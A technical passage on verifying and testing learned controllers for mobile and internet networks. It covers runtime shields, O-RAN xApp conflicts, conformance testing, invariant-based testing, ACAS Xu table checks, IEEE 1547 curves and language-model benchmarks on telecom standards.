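Another recent shield, DeRAN, does enforce limits derived from 3GPP and O-RAN specifications. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a live 5G testbed. DeRAN replaces a neural network with readable formulas and rules, then corrects any action that breaks the limits. If it detects a risk that the limits do not cover, it repeats an action that previously passed verification. DeRAN earned 78% of the original controller's reward for slicing and 87% for handover. Most of that loss probably comes from simplifying the policy, not from the shield. Such limits can exclude invalid settings, but the controller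 may still choose poorly among valid ones.

### The fallback may break the property too

A shield must replace a forbidden action with another, which may also be wrong. RFC 9743 advises deactivating an experimental algorithm that misbehaves, but this also requires an acceptable algorithm to take over. CUBIC is an obvious fallback for Aurora because the IETF has standardised it, but the engineer must still choose CUBIC's starting window. If CUBIC inherits a window of 1,000 packets on a collapsing network, it will begin by sending far too much.

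*FAROS* (2026), a controller for network slices, filters out actions that break its limits. If every candidate fails this check, it carries out one of two fixed actions, which therefore need a separate justification.

A scheduler that stays within resource limits may still serve urgent packets too late. *Agentic Quantum Deep Reinforcement Learning for RAN Slicing* (2026) describes a scheduler that first adjusts the learned policy's output to fit the available capacity. This adjustment does not ensure that urgent packets go first, so when their delays approach the allowed maximum, the scheduler switches to a simple rule that serves the packet with the earliest deadline.

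The best reply is that a fallback can be small enough to verify completely. VeriRAN's replaces the previous shares with a mixture of 45% of the old values and 55% of the fixed ones. If urgent traffic had its minimum share of 25%, its new share is

0.45 × 25% + 0.55 × 55% = 41.5%

This meets even the higher minimum of 40%, and a larger starting share gives a larger result. However, the fallback can exceed the limit on changes. If broadband starts at 65%, the largest share the rules permit, its new share is 44.65%, a drop of 20.35 points when the limit is 20. The excess is trivial in practice, and a final check on the fallback would remove it, but it shows that even a two-line rule can break a limit in the same shield.

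### A correction changes the next measurement

In a control loop, each correction affects what the controller measures next. Suppose a learned controller keeps raising its sending rate and a shield keeps cutting it. The controller measures low delay, which it may treat as spare capacity, and selects an even higher rate. If the shield allows the increase once delay is low, the rate may swing up and down, even though each correction is reasonable by itself.

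Designers have several ways to reduce this risk. VeriRAN limits the size of each change. FAROS replaces an acceptable action only if the alternative scores better by a set margin, so small fluctuations don't cause constant switching. *SlicePlanner* (2026) checks an action against logical rules before applying it, waits for the network to settle, and then compares performance with that under the earlier setting. Training can also help, as in Aumayr and colleagues' study, where the shield reports the executed action to the agent so that the agent can learn from the right one.

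These measures can delay protection. If urgent traffic starts with 25% of capacity, one step of VeriRAN's fallback raises its share to 41.5%, and the share takes several more seconds to approach the intended 55%. SlicePlanner may detect a harmful change only after the settling period.

None of them proves that the loop is stable, either. Stability is a property of a run, and proving it requires an environment model that includes the controller, the shield and the network. VeriRAN's tests could not have revealed instability, because every controller received the same prepared sequence of network states regardless of its earlier actions.

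### The check has to finish in time

A solver like those used for diffRL may take ten minutes on one query, while an agent that acts every 250 milliseconds makes 2,400 decisions. Soundrarajan and colleagues chose a decision tree partly because they consider more rigorous verifiers impractical in real time.

Most of the computation can happen beforehand, though. Alshiekh and colleagues solve the game before the controller starts, which leaves only a quick choice at run time, and VeriRAN's rules are a few comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey, divides the work in this way, placing formal verification of policies in the slower, non-real-time controller and shielding in the near-real-time one.

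A precomputed shield goes out of date when its model does, so an operator has to recompute it after adding a cell or changing a service-level agreement. The operator also needs a rule for what happens when a check doesn't finish in time. Letting the unchecked action through removes the protection, but keeping the previous setting may be dangerous when conditions are changing quickly.

### Several controllers may conflict

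Two shields can each approve an action and together allow a violation. Suppose an area has coverage as long as at least one of two cells is on, and a different xApp controls each cell. Each shield checks that the other cell is on and allows its own cell to switch off. If both cells switch off at the same time, the area loses coverage. Each shield's model wrongly assumes that the other cell will stay on.

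O-RAN's specification for the near-real-time controller lists three kinds of conflict between xApps, according to *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (2025). In a direct conflict, xApps try to change the same setting. In an indirect conflict, they change different settings that affect the same part of the network, as in the example. An implicit conflict involves a less obvious interaction and is the hardest to detect. *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025) reports that the O-RAN Alliance has published a separate specification on detecting, resolving and avoiding conflicts.

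One way to resolve conflicts between xApps is to give one priority and reject conflicting requests from the others. However, this can block a shield's correction. If a shield sends a wake command to a cell but an energy-saving xApp has priority, the cell stays asleep. The final safety check should therefore come after conflicts are resolved. VeriRAN, for example, combines the proposals of its own two agents before the shield checks the result.

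Operators can also look for conflicts before deployment. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes PACIFISTA, which runs O-RAN applications in a controlled test environment and measures how severely they interfere with one another. This can reveal only conflicts that occur under the tested conditions. The system in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) monitors for conflicts during operation, using a catalogue of which settings affect which performance measures. It identifies an implicit conflict when it detects an effect missing from the catalogue, so it can recognise the conflict only after the network has been affected.

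A single shield for all the controllers could prevent the two-cell failure, because it would receive both requests to switch off. But its model would have to cover every combination of the controllers' actions. Ten xApps with three possible actions each have 59,049 combinations at every step. The xApps' suppliers would also have to agree on who builds the shield and which properties it enforces.

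## Testing controllers when proof is out of reach

An operator that buys an xApp may get a working program without the neural network's weights, in which case it cannot run a solver on the policy. A supplier that has the weights may still find that its queries time out, or that its model of the radio network is too crude for a proof or a shield. Both can still run the controller and judge what it does. Telecoms companies have tested products against standards this way for decades, but the method only works if the standard specifies which outcomes are correct.

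### Test purposes, test cases and verdicts

Conformance testing uses a method that goes back to ISO/IEC 9646, an international standard from the early 1990s. A tester takes one clause of a technical standard and writes a test purpose, a short statement of the behaviour to check. The tester then writes a test case, which lists the messages to send and the replies that count as correct, and a programmer turns it into code for the test equipment. 3GPP and ETSI write this code in TTCN-3, a programming language designed for testing.

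A test purpose for event A3 might read:

*With a connected phone that has A3 reporting switched on, when a neighbouring cell stays better than the serving cell by more than the margin for the whole time-to-trigger, the phone sends a measurement report.*

The test equipment imitates both cells and controls their power. For the 4 dB margin in the earlier example, it might hold the serving cell at −100 dBm and raise the neighbour from −110 to −90 dBm. The neighbour ends up 10 dB stronger, which leaves room for errors in the phone's measurements.

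Each run ends in a verdict. "Pass" means the phone did what the purpose requires, and "fail" means it broke the clause. A run is "inconclusive" if the phone did nothing wrong but the test never reached the behaviour it was meant to check, perhaps because the connection dropped before the neighbour's power rose. In TTCN-3 a verdict can get worse during a run but never better, so a correct report at the end does not cancel an earlier error.

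In a white paper, the O-RAN ALLIANCE (2025) describes its test specifications and its processes for certifying products and awarding badges. According to CCI Testbed's *Conformance*, the tests at one test centre cover the interface between the radio unit and the distributed unit, the part of a base station that schedules transmissions. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *71 new or updated O-RAN technical documents released since November 2025* includes version 5.00 of a test specification for R1, the interface between an application (rApp) and the non-real-time controller.

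*Consistent and Repeatable Testing of O-RAN Distributed Unit (O-DU) across Continents* (2024) compares tests of a distributed unit at two of the Alliance's centres and reports that the deployment technology and the test environment influenced both performance and conformance results. A test result is therefore hard to interpret without a record of the set-up.

### Input-output conformance

Jan Tretmans, a Dutch computer scientist, gave conformance an exact definition in the 1990s. It uses traces, which are sequences of the messages that pass in and out of a product. Silence counts as an output, because failing to reply can be an error. An implementation *i* conforms to a specification *s* if, for every trace σ that *s* allows,

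out(i after σ) ⊆ out(s after σ)

Here "out" means the set of outputs that can come next, and ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. So after any sequence that the specification allows, the product may do only what the specification permits at that point. It doesn't have to be able to do everything permitted.

The F1 interface, which 3GPP specifies, is a small example. It connects a base station's central unit (CU) to a distributed unit (DU). Before they can work together, the DU sends a setup request, which the CU accepts or rejects. A simplified specification of the CU has three states.

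| State | Input the model covers | Permitted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unconnected | Setup request, which leads to Deciding | Silence |
| Deciding | None | Accept, which leads to Connected; or reject, which leads back to Unconnected |
| Connected | None | Silence |

Four possible CUs then give these results:

| Behaviour of the CU | Trace so far | Next output | Permitted next | Conforms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
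| Accepts every request | Request | Accept | Accept or reject | Yes |
| Rejects every request | Request | Reject | Accept or reject | Yes |
| Sometimes never replies | Request | Silence | Accept or reject | No |
| Sends its acceptance twice | Request, accept | Accept | Silence | No |

The CU that rejects everything conforms, although nobody could use it. A test of what happens after connection would be inconclusive rather than a fail, because this CU never connects. The definition also doesn't constrain how the CU responds if the DU sends a second request while connected, because no trace in the model contains such a request. The tester would have to use the full standard to extend the model before testing that case.

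Some clauses on the real interface are more specific. If a rejection includes a waiting time of 10 seconds, the DU must stay silent for at least that long before it asks again, so a single early request fails the test. The CU's silence is harder to test, because a tester cannot wait forever for a reply and has to choose a time limit.

Engineers can also connect two products and see whether they work together. *Enabling and Validating F1 Interoperability Between Open-Source 5G RAN Stacks* (2026), published by Virginia Tech, concerns interoperability between OCUDU and OpenAirInterface. Products that work together may still not conform to the standard, because they may share a misreading of it. Conforming products may also fail to work together if they have taken different options that the standard allows. OpenAirInterface and srsRAN, for example, differ in how they handle a command that lists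 an inactive data session.

### Why one verdict is not enough for a learned controller

Tests of message formats work the same way whether or not a neural network produced the message. Handover decisions are harder to test. After a valid A3 report, the standard permits the base station either to hand the phone over or to keep it, so the base station passes whichever it chooses. Testing the decision requires a stricter rule, such as an operator's requirement that a phone must not stay on a cell whose signal has fallen below a stated level.

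Testers have to repeat the whole set of tests each time a learned controller is retrained, just as engineers have to repeat a proof. When a programmer changes one function of a hand-written controller, testers can often concentrate on the parts that use that function.

A single run is also weak evidence when results vary. The same xApp may meet a slice's service-level agreement in one simulated afternoon and violate it in the next because users move differently. Aurora adds further variation by drawing its actions at random. The tester therefore needs many runs to estimate how often the controller fails.

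Suppose the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, the tester chooses *n* so that this chance is at most 5% when *p* is 0.001:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2.9957 / 0.0010005 ≈ 2,994.2

That comes to 2,995 runs, about three divided by the failure rate. The last column below assumes each run takes ten minutes on a single emulator.

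| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free runs needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 2 days |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 21 days |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 208 days |

A test plan can allow for failures, but it then needs more runs. Allowing one failure raises the number of runs for the middle row to about 4,740. The tester has to choose the plan before testing starts, because adding runs until the results look good reduces the confidence below 95%.

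The runs have to be independent, so individual decisions cannot be counted as separate runs. An xApp may make thousands of decisions in ten minutes, but each one affects the measurements for the next, and a single traffic jam or faulty cell can spoil hundreds in a row. Counting the whole ten minutes as one run is safer.

The result also applies only to the mix of conditions tested. If that mix resembles the conditions Aurora trained on, all 2,995 runs could succeed without any of them requiring full backoff. An engineer concerned about congestion collapse needs another series of runs under heavy loss, counted separately.

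Repeated retraining can also invalidate the calculation. A version that fails in 1 in 1,000 runs has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. If a supplier trains 20 such versions and tests each one this way, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The supplier should test the chosen version again on new runs before claiming anything about its failure rate.

### 3GPP's tests for AI functions

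3GPP covers the testing of AI functions in TS 28.105, its specification for managing machine learning in mobile networks. The October 2025 edition, ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025), is version 19.3.0, which is no longer the latest. A change to 3GPP's code repository, ruiyue's *Replace TS28105_AiMlNrm.yaml with the latest version in R19* (2026), updated the accompanying data model from version 19.4.0 to 19.5.0.

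Testing comes after training and validation. According to the clause, as reproduced in a draft 3GPP change request, the tester measures how the model performs on testing data. If the result is unacceptable or misses the requirements set beforehand, the consumer may ask the producer to retrain the model. The consumer is whoever uses the management service, such as an operator's management system, and the producer is whoever provides it. According to slides from 3GPP (2024), either side can start a test, and models that will work together can be tested together.

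That description includes no pass mark, so the operator has to supply one, much as it has to supply the limits for an xApp. The indicators in the slides include accuracy, precision, recall and mean squared error, all of which compare a model's output with a known right answer. They suit a model that forecasts tomorrow's load, because the operator can measure the actual load the next day. They are of little use for a policy that decides which cell to switch off, because the operator never finds out what would have happened with another choice.

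Beyond test data, the specification has clauses on emulating a model's use, including the choice of emulation environment, on managing reinforcement learning, and on recording past inferences with their context. It also covers the management of AI for energy saving, mobility and load balancing, which are typical jobs for learned controllers. But according to an August 2025 proposal to 3GPP, it still lacked general procedures for training, testing, deploying and using a model.

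Another part of Release 19 concerns AI on the radio interface, the link between phone and base station. For example, a phone might predict which of a cell's beams will be strongest without measuring them all. The work on testing such functions covers performance under reference conditions, generalisation to conditions unlike those in training, and monitoring, meaning whether the system detects that a model has stopped working well. Test equipment controls every beam, so it can check a prediction against the beam that is actually strongest, but most xApp decisions have no known correct answer to check against.

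Groups within 3GPP may mean different things by a test. The contents of a draft report by 3GPP (2025) include an analysis of terminology across the organisation, covering the term "ML model testing".

### INVARAN and rules inferred from normal runs

A tester without a specification still needs a test oracle, a way to decide whether an outcome is right. *Invariant-Guided Logical Testing of Open RAN Controllers* (Yang, Ranjbar and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) derives an oracle from the program's own behaviour. Its tool, INVARAN, records a program during normal operation, infers rules that held throughout, and then looks for unusual inputs that break them.

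During 24 hours of normal operation, ten simulated radio nodes, each with one to five cells and about 15 phones per cell, exchanged messages with the controller software. This period included ordinary problems such as brief disconnections, but no malicious or malformed messages. INVARAN logged the values of the program's variables and inferred rules from them, for example that a measured signal strength is always negative.

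Existing software can infer simple rules of this type for variables in the same part of a program. INVARAN also infers rules about variables that change together, even if they are far apart in the code. Suppose messages from cell 1 mention phones *a* and *b*, and messages from cell 3 mention *c* and *d*. The phones form two separate groups, so cell and phone might be linked. When phone *c* moves to cell 1, the groups merge and INVARAN discards the possible link. But each radio node keeps reporting on its own cells, so those groups stay separate over thousands of messages and INVARAN keeps the rule linking nodes to cells.

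Many rule violations are harmless. If a test message contains a positive signal strength, which is impossible, the rule that signal strength is negative fails as soon as the program reads the message. This is a defect only if the program then fails to catch and discard the value. INVARAN therefore analyses the code to find rules about values that the program has already checked, or never checks but goes on to use. It reports only violations of these "critical" rules as possible defects.

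INVARAN found nine previously unknown problems in two open-source controller platforms, SD-RAN and the O-RAN Software Community's. Two were crashes and seven were logical errors, in which the program kept running but did something wrong. Four of the logical errors were missing checks on incoming measurements, such as whether a node really controls the cell it reports on. Two were missing permission checks, which let one application cancel another's supply of data. In the last, an application's record of a phone could become out of date, and the application then ignored the phone's reports indefinitely. Developers had confirmed five of the nine problems and fixed two of those five by the time the paper appeared.

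Only the two missing permission checks broke an explicit requirement in a specification. Yang, Ranjbar and colleagues class the four missing measurement checks as breaches of general expectations, because O-RAN's documents stress the importance of the measurements but don't require those checks. They found no relevant rule for the other three. A conformance suite drawn only from explicit requirements could therefore have caught at most two of the nine. The permission requirement is so general that a tester applying it would have had to examine every internal interface.

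A comparison with an earlier tool, ORANalyst, suggests that INVARAN found more defects because of its oracle. ORANalyst produces test messages in a similar way but detects only crashes. In 24-hour runs on an xApp that steers phones between cells, INVARAN reached just 2% more of the code than ORANalyst, yet it found three defects while ORANalyst found none. AFL++, a general-purpose testing tool, also found none by itself, but it found three once the researchers gave it INVARAN's rules.

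The nine defects matter to learned controllers because they affect what a controller receives, which a proof about its neural network does not cover. None of them is a bad decision by a neural network.

### False alarms and inherited faults

The researchers inspected the critical rules for two xApps by hand, the traffic steering one and one that monitors performance.

| xApp and type of rule | Rules inferred | Critical | Critical rules judged wrong | Critical violations in testing | Real defects among them |
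|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, single values and simple relations | 632 | 85 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Steering, linked variables | 798 | 97 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring, single values and simple relations | 349 | 23 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Monitoring, linked variables | 642 | 67 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Of the 272 critical rules, 24 (9%) were wrong, but they caused four of the nine alarms. Wrong rules can be expected to cause more than their share, because they break as soon as a test supplies a harmless value that the normal runs lacked, whereas a sound rule breaks only when the program has a defect. One false alarm came from a rule that a phone's service-quality code is always 1 or 2. Other codes are valid, but the simulated phones performed only basic tasks and never used them.

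Four false alarms are few enough for a person to check. Without the filter, that person would have had to read 68 more violations, none of them a real defect. The number of defects INVARAN misses is unknown. The researchers did not examine all the rules it set aside as non-critical, and INVARAN cannot infer anything about code that the normal runs never reached.

INVARAN also shares a more serious weakness with specifications generated from recorded data. If a fault is present during normal operation, it becomes part of the rules, and a corrected program might then set off an alarm. Yang, Ranjbar and colleagues argue that recordings are still a better source than the code, since rules inferred from faulty code describe everything the fault permits, including behaviour that never occurs in normal use. This is a good argument for defects that only unusual inputs trigger, which include most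 of those they found, but it doesn't help with a policy that learned faulty behaviour in training and repeats it in normal operation.

INVARAN's filter would probably also work less well inside a learned policy. The filter identifies a check by finding a point where the program either continues or rejects the input, and a neural network's layers contain no such point. An engineer could still infer rules about the network's inputs and outputs, but would have to do so again after each retraining.

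### Testing an rApp in a closed loop

INVARAN feeds a program unusual messages. A tester also needs to know whether an application works when its decisions change the network it is measuring. *A development and validation framework for AI/ML-driven rApps in open RAN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for testing this, from ETRI (a South Korean research institute) and Northeastern University.

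The example is an energy-saving rApp. A neural network forecasts how much of each cell's capacity will be in use at the next time step and how many phones will be connected. If the forecasts fall below fixed thresholds, the rApp switches the cell off. The rApp runs on a non-real-time controller connected to a commercial emulator, which imitates 12 cells and 50 people walking around while making voice calls. The emulator applies each command, and its next measurements reflect the change.

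The framework time-stamps and links every measurement, decision and command, so a tester can trace a switched-off cell back to the forecast that caused it. It also checks that units and reporting intervals agree, that each command is within its allowed range and that the cell changed state. A mismatch counts as a failed validation. Suppose the emulator reports 40% use as 0.4 and the rApp expects a percentage. The rApp would read the value as 0.4% and switch off a fairly busy cell, even though its neural network and thresholds were correct. Testing the model on stored data would miss this error.

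In the demonstration, the rApp switched a cell from active to inactive and the emulated network used less power. Kim and colleagues call this functional validation and acknowledge that they did not measure the rApp's overall energy savings, compare it with other methods, or test any reinforcement learning. They also ran a second rApp alongside the first, but the framework cannot resolve conflicts between them. The demonstration is also not a conformance test of the emulator's management interface, because the interface carries the right information but omits low-level details of the protocol.

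The oracle here is the rApp's intended logic, which can be used with the forecasts and thresholds to calculate whether the cell should have been switched off. Whether switching it off was wise depends on the forecast being right and on other cells covering the same streets. To test that, an engineer could define a failure as any phone losing service because of a switched-off cell, and replay many different days of traffic through the same loop. Supporting a claim that this happens on fewer than 1 day in 1,000 would require 2,995 failure-free days. If the emulator runs in real time, that would take more than eight years on one copy, or about a month on a hundred.

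## Using standards as ground truth for evaluation

A tester can calculate whether an energy-saving rApp followed its own logic, but not whether switching off a cell was the best decision. Every controller trained by reinforcement learning has this problem. Zangooei and colleagues explain that in supervised learning, a labelled data set gives the expected output for many inputs, while in reinforcement learning there is "no predefined ground truth" for a given state. The reward scores what happened after an action, but doesn't show how much better another action would have been.

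INVARAN gets around this by inferring rules from a program's normal runs, but those rules can include the program's own faults. A technical standard is an attractive alternative because people agreed on it independently of the controller under test. How much evaluators can verify with a standard depends on whether it provides the exact output for every input, a limit on the output, or an established algorithm for comparison.

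### Exact outputs in aircraft collision avoidance

The best-studied exact standard is for ACAS Xu, a system that advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft (the intruder) comes too close. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the standards committee RTCA SC-147 developed ACAS Xu. The European edition of the standard, EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standard (MOPS) for ACAS Xu*, has a separate volume describing the algorithm.

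Once a second, the system takes seven values, including the distance and angle to the intruder, both aircraft's speeds and the previous advisory. It looks them up in tables that score five possible advisories ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side) and issues the highest-scoring one. The designers calculated the scores in advance from a mathematical model of how encounters unfold. Unlike designers of congestion controllers, they therefore had a best action for every state in the table, at least according to the model.

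The tables are too large for most aircraft. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, report that even a version reduced about 180-fold takes up more than 2 GB, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce them. The resulting 45 networks together take up 2.4 MB, according to *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021).

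*Reluplex* (2017) used these networks as the case study for a new solver, because the 1.5 million simulated encounters in earlier tests could not rule out faults between the tested points. Its properties describe sensible behaviour in parts of the input space, such as advising a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. A network can satisfy them and still give different advice from the table in many other states. The networks were also trained on an early version of the table, according to *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), so a proof about them establishes little about the final standard.

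### Checking a network against the whole table

Later researchers compared networks with the table directly. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021) proposed a hybrid of neural networks and table entries. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, the method divides the input space into boxes whose edges are values in the table. For each box, a verification tool checks whether every advisory the network can give there is consistent with the table. If the tool can't confirm this, the system stores the table's entries for that box and uses them instead. The study covered 304,000 boxes, all with the aircraft at the same altitude and at fixed speeds. Its two best configurations agreed with the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8%.

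Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center instead ran their networks at every point in the table. They used two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents.

| System | Points in all tables | Average agreement | Points the networks got wrong | Size of networks and stored corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 2.15 million | 99.65% | about 7,500 | 4.76 MiB |
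| VCAS | 36.5 million | 97.77% | about 813,000 | 222.83 MiB |

The system stores the correct advisory for each point where a network is wrong, so the network and the stored corrections together match the table at every point. A very poor network would give the same guarantee but need more storage. The agreement rate therefore measures how well the network compresses the table, not how safe the combined system is.

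Christensen and colleagues deliberately tested the network on its training data. This is normally a serious mistake, because a model may have memorised the answers. Here memorisation is the aim, because the table is finite and contains every output the network must produce.

Their guarantee doesn't cover the space between points. HCAS has 41 values for the intruder's bearing, which are 9 degrees apart if evenly spaced. The combined system rounds each measurement to the nearest point, so the bearing can be off by up to 4.5 degrees. At 10,000 feet, that misplaces the intruder by nearly 800 feet sideways. The original systems interpolate the scores between neighbouring points and may choose a different advisory there. The earlier method of checking boxes does cover that space.

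HCAS and VCAS also differ from the standardised systems. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the standards cover speeds from 0 to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that, at similar spacing, each part of a full ACAS Xu table would have about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 in HCAS.

### Matching the table and avoiding collisions

A network that reproduces the table exactly may still let aircraft collide if the table is wrong. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, looked for collisions directly. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, that the aircraft follows every advisory instantly, and that the intruder flies straight at constant speed. They calculated backwards from every position in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart at the same altitude to find out whether an encounter that starts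 outside the system's range could lead there.

The search usually found such an encounter in less than a minute, and replaying it on the original networks produced the same near-collision. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it when the system commanded it to turn back. The researchers proved safety for some restricted speeds, such as 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second for the system's own aircraft, but only for a version that rounds its inputs.

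These failures would have been hard to find with random testing. When Bak and Tran simulated 1.5 million encounters at the same altitude, an average of 17 ended in a near-collision. When the aircraft began at different altitudes and converged, the average was 0.07.

These failures could come from the table or from the networks' imperfect copy of it. In one failure, a slow aircraft starts to turn as soon as the intruder comes into range and is still hit. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range, so a perfect copy of the table would probably not have helped. In another, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. They suspect the networks handle this jump badly. An engineer could look up the same states in the table to see whether it gives the same advice. An exact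 standard can therefore help locate a fault even when following the standard doesn't guarantee safety.

### The voltage curve in IEEE 1547

IEEE 1547-2018 is a standard for connecting equipment such as solar inverters to electricity networks. An inverter can influence local voltage by injecting or absorbing reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. The standard includes a curve relating voltage to reactive power, which *Computationally Efficient Spline-Based Modeling of DER Dynamics for Voltage Stability* (2025) describes as a series of straight lines.

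Suppose the curve is set so that the inverter exchanges no reactive power between 0.98 and 1.02 times the nominal voltage, and absorbs 44% of its rated power at 1.08. Between 1.02 and 1.08 the requirement rises in a straight line, so at 1.05 the inverter must absorb

44% × (1.05 − 1.02) / (1.08 − 1.02) = 22%

An inverter that absorbs 15% at this voltage is wrong. A tester still has to allow a tolerance, because real behaviour doesn't follow the lines exactly, as the 2025 study also notes.

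A neural network with only two ReLU neurons can reproduce the whole upper half of this curve:

absorption = (0.44 / 0.06) × [ReLU(v − 1.02) − ReLU(v − 1.08)]

Proving that a network matches the curve would therefore be easy but not very useful, since ordinary code can compute the curve. Researchers have used learning for harder problems. *Optimal Design of Volt/VAR Control Rules of Inverters using Deep Learning* (2022) treats choosing the curve's settings as training a neural network. *Learning Provably Stable Local Volt/Var Controllers for Efficient Network Operation* (2022) concerns learned controllers that can be proved stable, which is a different guarantee from matching a particular curve.

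### Permitted ranges and the problem of ranking

IEEE 1547 also limits how the curve's settings may vary. *Optimal Design of Volt/VAR Control Rules for Inverter-Interfaced Distributed Energy Resources* (2022) calculates a separate curve within those limits for each inverter on a power line, based on the demand expected over the next two hours. An evaluator can use the standard to mark a curve outside the limits as wrong, but not to decide which of two permitted curves is better. The paper ranks permitted curves by how close they keep the line's voltages to a desirable profile, a measure the researchers chose themselves.

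The same problem arises with an operator's limit on an xApp. Suppose a policy allows at most half of an antenna array to be off, and the operator tests three xApps:

| xApp | Behaviour | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Never switches anything off | Yes |
| B | Switches half the array off on quiet nights | Yes |
| C | Usually behaves like B, but once switched 60% off | No |

The limit is enough to reject C but not to distinguish A from B, even though A saves no energy. Ranking xApps by their distance from the limit would be worse, because A would come first. To compare A and B fairly, the operator has to choose another measure, such as energy used while every user still gets the agreed service.

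Counting violations is an unreliable way to rank controllers that break a limit. One xApp might exceed the limit by 1% on a hundred quiet nights, and another might switch off the whole array once during an emergency. The policy doesn't specify how many small violations are as bad as one large one.

### BBRv1 and verdicts without a threshold

Congestion control has no table of correct sending rates, yet the first version of BBR (BBRv1) failed RFC 9743's criterion on high packet loss even though the criterion has no numerical limit. Duke and Fairhurst report that when several BBRv1 senders shared a link whose buffer was too small, they caused a sustained rate of packet loss. "Too small" meant less than roughly 1.5 times the bandwidth-delay product, which is the amount of data in transit when the link is full but no queue has formed. For a 100 Mbps link with a 40-millisecond round trip, this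 is

100,000,000 × 0.04 = 4,000,000 bits

or about 333 packets of 1,500 bytes. The problem would then appear with a buffer smaller than about 500 packets. A test with a single sender, or with room for 1,000 packets, might have missed it.

This verdict came from experiments and expert judgement, and later versions of BBR fixed the fault. Evaluators can therefore reach a clear answer with an open criterion when the behaviour is bad enough. A controller that caused heavy loss for only two seconds whenever a new sender joined would be harder to judge.

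### Comparing a learned controller with CUBIC

All the senders in the BBRv1 case used the same algorithm. For links with mixed algorithms, RFC 9743 considers whether a new algorithm could do more harm than the IETF's existing standards. The baseline is the harm a standard algorithm causes, so the tester needs two experiments.

Suppose two CUBIC senders share a 100 Mbps link and each gets 50 Mbps. The tester replaces one with a learned controller, and the remaining CUBIC sender gets only 20 Mbps, so the replacement has reduced its throughput by 30 Mbps. Without the CUBIC-only test, the tester might overestimate this reduction. For instance, if the remaining sender had a longer round trip, it might have received only 30 Mbps when competing with another CUBIC sender, and the replacement would then have reduced its throughput by 10 Mbps. The tester should compare latency and packet loss in the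 same way.

When Aurora and CUBIC run separately on identical links with 1% random loss, Aurora makes better use of its link. This is evidence that Aurora copes well with that loss, but not that a CUBIC sender would get a reasonable share of a link used by both.

The tests must also include different kinds of traffic. Many internet transfers finish during slow start, the opening phase in which a sender increases its rate exponentially. A controller that shares a link well with an hour-long download might still delay these short transfers. RFC 9743 requires proposals to consider how short and long transfers affect each other. It also covers coexistence with real-time traffic such as video calls, which needs limited capacity but has strict limits on delay.

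CUBIC is a reasonable baseline for how a controller treats other traffic, but a poor model to imitate. On the 100 Mbps link above, a router takes 200 milliseconds to empty a full 2,500 kB buffer. CUBIC tends to fill the buffer, which can add that delay for everyone sharing the link. A learned controller that keeps the queue short would be better for video calls, but it would score lower in an evaluation that rewarded similarity to CUBIC.

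A solver could in principle compare Aurora with CUBIC, since diffRL's method allows a trusted baseline as the second policy. However, CUBIC calculates its window partly from the time since the last loss, which is not among Aurora's inputs, so the same Aurora inputs can correspond to many different CUBIC decisions. The tester would have to compare whole runs, using a model of the link, instead of single decisions.

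### Benchmarks that score language models on standards

Language models can be tested on the text of the standards, where questions have known answers. TeleQnA, published in 2023, contains 10,000 multiple-choice questions drawn from telecoms specifications, research papers and other sources. In *CellularS2-Bench*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that a significant number of entries in this and similar data sets were inaccurate, since language models had written many of them. They corrected part of the material and added 10,269 questions and labelling tasks based on 3GPP specifications and 43 known vulnerabilities. One expert prepared or checked each item, and two others had to approve it.

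| Task | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected TeleQnA questions, multiple choice | 95.2% | 85.2% |
| New questions about one clause, multiple choice | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| New questions about one clause, written answers (two sets) | 32.0% and 35.7% | 32.0% and 34.6% |
| Questions that combine several clauses, written answers | 21.2% | 19.4% |
| The same questions, with text retrieved from the standards | 71.2% | 90.0% |

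In the first four rows, the models worked without access to the standards. Both models answered multiple-choice questions correctly about 90% of the time but gave fully correct written answers only about a third of the time, even when the answer was in a single clause of a standard. A high score on TeleQnA is therefore weak evidence that a model could explain a requirement to an engineer.

The last row is closer to how an engineer would use a language model, with the documents at hand. Its results depend on a prototype retrieval system that Xie and colleagues built. Another language model graded the written answers against the reference answers, so some of these scores may be slightly too high or too low.

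Stating a standard's rules correctly is also different from following them. A language model might correctly state the 10-second wait that can follow a rejected F1 setup request, and then write a program that resends the request after one second. Only running or analysing the program would reveal the fault. Aurora can't answer any question about RFC 9743, but it may still meet some of the RFC's criteria.

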